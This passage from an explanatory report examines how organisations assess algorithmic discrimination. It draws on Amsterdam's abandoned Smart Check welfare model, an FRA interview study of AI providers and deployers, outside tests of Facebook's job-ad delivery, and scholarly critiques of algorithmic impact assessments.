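Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, says it used everything that supporters of responsible AI recommend and still went ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He warned before the pilot that correcting bias against migrants as a whole might leave hard-to-detect bias against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular postcodes. He also questioned whether a government should use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do.

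The city's experience supports part of each view. Its assessment led it to stop, but the documents it completed before the pilot did not. In its Algorithm Register entry, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate. The pilot did not confirm these claims. The city stopped because it measured results for real applicants and a politician was willing to act on them. Smart Check is therefore better evidence for a limited trial with a real option to stop than for assessment on paper.

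This case gives less support to De Zwart's broader conclusion that no amount of testing could have made such a system acceptable, because Smart Check had a badly chosen threshold and a subjective label, both of which another team might avoid. But improving the model would not address an objection to predicting people's behaviour in this way, and the Participation Council raised much the same objection 20 months before the city stopped the project.

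The project meets one test of success, because an assessment stopped Smart Check, but nobody has shown that women or migrants were treated more equally as a result. The city went back to its caseworkers, who had their own bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision".

### What other organisations assess

Amsterdam was unusually thorough in its assessment. FRA's December 2025 study of high-risk AI drew on 38 interviews held in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. The interviewees were 11 providers, 10 deployers, five people whose organisations were both, and 12 experts. They worked on asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits.

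None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Some also looked for bias, and FRA found more awareness of discrimination than in a similar study in 2020. In most areas, however, they overlooked the right most closely connected with their own work:

| Area | What providers and deployers mentioned | A right none of them mentioned |
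|---|---|---|
| Asylum | Bias or data protection (all), access to a remedy (five of six) | Liberty, e.g. if a system influences detention |
| Education | Bias (all), privacy or data protection (four of five) | Education |
| Employment | Mainly bias, especially by gender, age, ethnicity or nationality | Choosing an occupation and working |
| Law enforcement | Bias (one of three, who thought audits had ruled it out) | The presumption of innocence |
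| Public benefits | Bias (five of eight), privacy or data protection (five of eight) | Social security and social assistance |

These omissions matter less if the only concern is discrimination, since an employer can find a gap between men and women without considering the right to choose an occupation. But such rights help to show how serious a gap is. For example, a system that underrates the reading ability of children who speak another language at home does more damage if schools use its scores to decide what those children learn.

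Mantelero has found a similar problem with DPIAs, which rarely cover more than data protection even though the GDPR requires organisations to consider people's rights and freedoms in general. An organisation that relies on its DPIA to find discrimination will therefore often miss it.

#### Finding a problem without fixing it

In one encouraging case from the interviews, a deployer noticed that an AI system might underrate the reading ability of children who speak another language at home, because they didn't know certain words or references. It asked the provider to adjust the texts and to let schools register which children were learning the language as a second language. The provider's other customers might benefit too, but FRA does not report whether the scores became fairer.

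An employer in the study measured bias by gender and age, which raised awareness but led to no new processes, measures or policies. Another deployer, which used a system to predict prisoners' behaviour, said two audits had found no bias in the variables. An expert told FRA that the same system seemed to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk scores. FRA did not test the system, so it is unclear who was right. However, an audit that finds no bias in the variables can still miss a disparity in the scores.

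Some of the measures against bias were also doubtful. One deployer removed applicants' addresses because an address can reveal social class, but then used each applicant's distance from the workplace. The US hiring company in Zuiderveen Borgesius's study had deliberately left that distance out of its scores. A recruitment expert described a better check, which is to try to predict each candidate's gender from the remaining data. If the prediction succeeds, the data still contain proxies for gender.

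In most cases FRA could not tell why an organisation had chosen a measure or whether anyone had tested it. Many organisations relied on human oversight, including some that gave staff little more than instructions or a training video. FRA concludes that evidence about which measures work is generally lacking.

The study has limits. FRA had trouble finding people willing to talk, it promised them anonymity, and 38 interviews cannot represent the whole market. The AI Act's assessment duties were also not yet in force, so the study can't show whether the new duty to do an FRIA will fail. It does suggest that many organisations will start with little experience. Studies of how teams work together on fairness, such as the one by Deng and colleagues, suggest the same.

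### Discrimination that outsiders found

Outsiders have sometimes found discrimination without seeing a company's assessment. Global Witness did so with Facebook's job advertisements, in France and elsewhere. Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann, explains in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* that Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and paid to advertise them on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording. Because the advertisements were neutral, any large difference in who saw them probably came from Facebook's system or from how people used the site.

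According to a CNN report carried by the US broadcaster KVIA, Global Witness found biases like those in France when it ran tests in the Netherlands, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French group Fondation des Femmes used the results in complaints.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate by gender. The Institute held that Meta should have monitored the algorithm and adjusted it (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). This part of the ruling matters for assessments because it treats Meta's failure to monitor the system's results as part of what the company did wrong.

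On 10 October 2025, the French equality body, the Défenseur des droits, similarly ruled that the system "constitutes indirect discrimination on the basis of sex", according to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. It recommended changes and gave Meta three months to say what it would do. LexisNexis reports that Meta replied that it disagreed and was considering its options. Neither body is a court, and these rulings alone do not force Meta to change the algorithm.

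The rulings show that people with no access to the code can use simple tests of the results to find a problem that the company had not corrected, although they do not show what Meta had assessed internally. They also reveal a gap in the council's assessment. If the council advertises its vacancies on Facebook, women may never see some of them, and comparing the applications it receives will not show who is missing. The council should ask the platform who saw each advertisement, or at least compare its applicants with the people qualified for the job.

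Outside testing usually comes after the harm, which seriously limits its value as a safeguard. Global Witness published its findings in 2023, and the equality bodies ruled about two years later. Hilde Weerts, a researcher on algorithmic fairness, goes further in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, saying that "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred". This is largely true of indirect discrimination, but a paired test can reveal direct discrimination before a tool ranks anyone.

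Outsiders can also find problems only in systems they can examine. Anyone can buy an advertisement on Facebook, but few people can run an employer's hiring tool on thousands of applications. To let the journalists study Smart Check, Amsterdam ran their tests on its own computers and gave them the totals. By contrast, most employers that students checked under New York's Local Law 144 had published no audit.

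### Who decides what counts as an impact?

Some scholars doubt that better forms or more training would solve these problems, because organisations control the assessments of their own projects. In his 2021 article *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst argues that only the developer has the information and expertise an assessment needs. Regulators therefore have to leave companies some discretion, which he argues they will use to protect themselves from liability and preserve their profits. Selbst expects this to make early changes to harmful systems difficult, at least in the short term.

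Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues make a related argument in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, also from 2021. An "impact" in an assessment is something people have agreed to measure, and it may differ from the harm somebody experiences. Organisations tend to prefer numbers they understand and can manage, and they may reduce those numbers while the harm continues.

Smart Check fits this second argument well, even though the city had no profit to protect and seems to have been sincere. The city defined the impact as the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It reduced the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch people but did not look at parents. Members of the Participation Council also saw intrusive checks and being distrusted by the authority as harms. Making wrongful investigations equally common among Dutch and non-Dutch people would not have reduced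 those harms, and the city could have done it by investigating more Dutch people.

The evidence for Selbst's argument about incentives is more mixed. One provider told FRA that customers had not shown enough interest in fundamental rights to justify writing internal guidelines, which is the kind of commercial reasoning Selbst describes. But Amsterdam abandoned a project that its staff wanted to continue. Its incentives were different, because after the childcare benefits scandal a Dutch politician had more to lose from a biased algorithm than from a cancelled one. Groot Wassink said other parties would rightly have criticised him. A company selling a hiring tool may not face similar pressure unless its customers or the authorities apply it.

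Selbst argues that even when companies comply imperfectly, their documents can help lawmakers learn how these systems work, and that regular assessments may gradually change what engineers regard as normal. This is the best reply to the structural criticism because it does not depend on companies being honest about every risk, since even an incomplete record can contain a figure that someone else knows how to interpret.

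The journalists used Amsterdam's records to check the city's claims, test other definitions of fairness and discover the bias against parents. But the records were not good enough for the city to reproduce the original division between training and test data when it re-ran parts of its analysis, and some results differed from those in its published bias report. The differences did not change the main findings, but they made it harder for outsiders to be sure of them.

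It is less certain whether the work built lasting expertise. City staff learned to measure bias in an algorithm and, perhaps more usefully, in their own decisions. But Berkers has left, and Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser, says the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Knowing how caseworkers are biased would be valuable even without an algorithm, because they still decide whom to investigate. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
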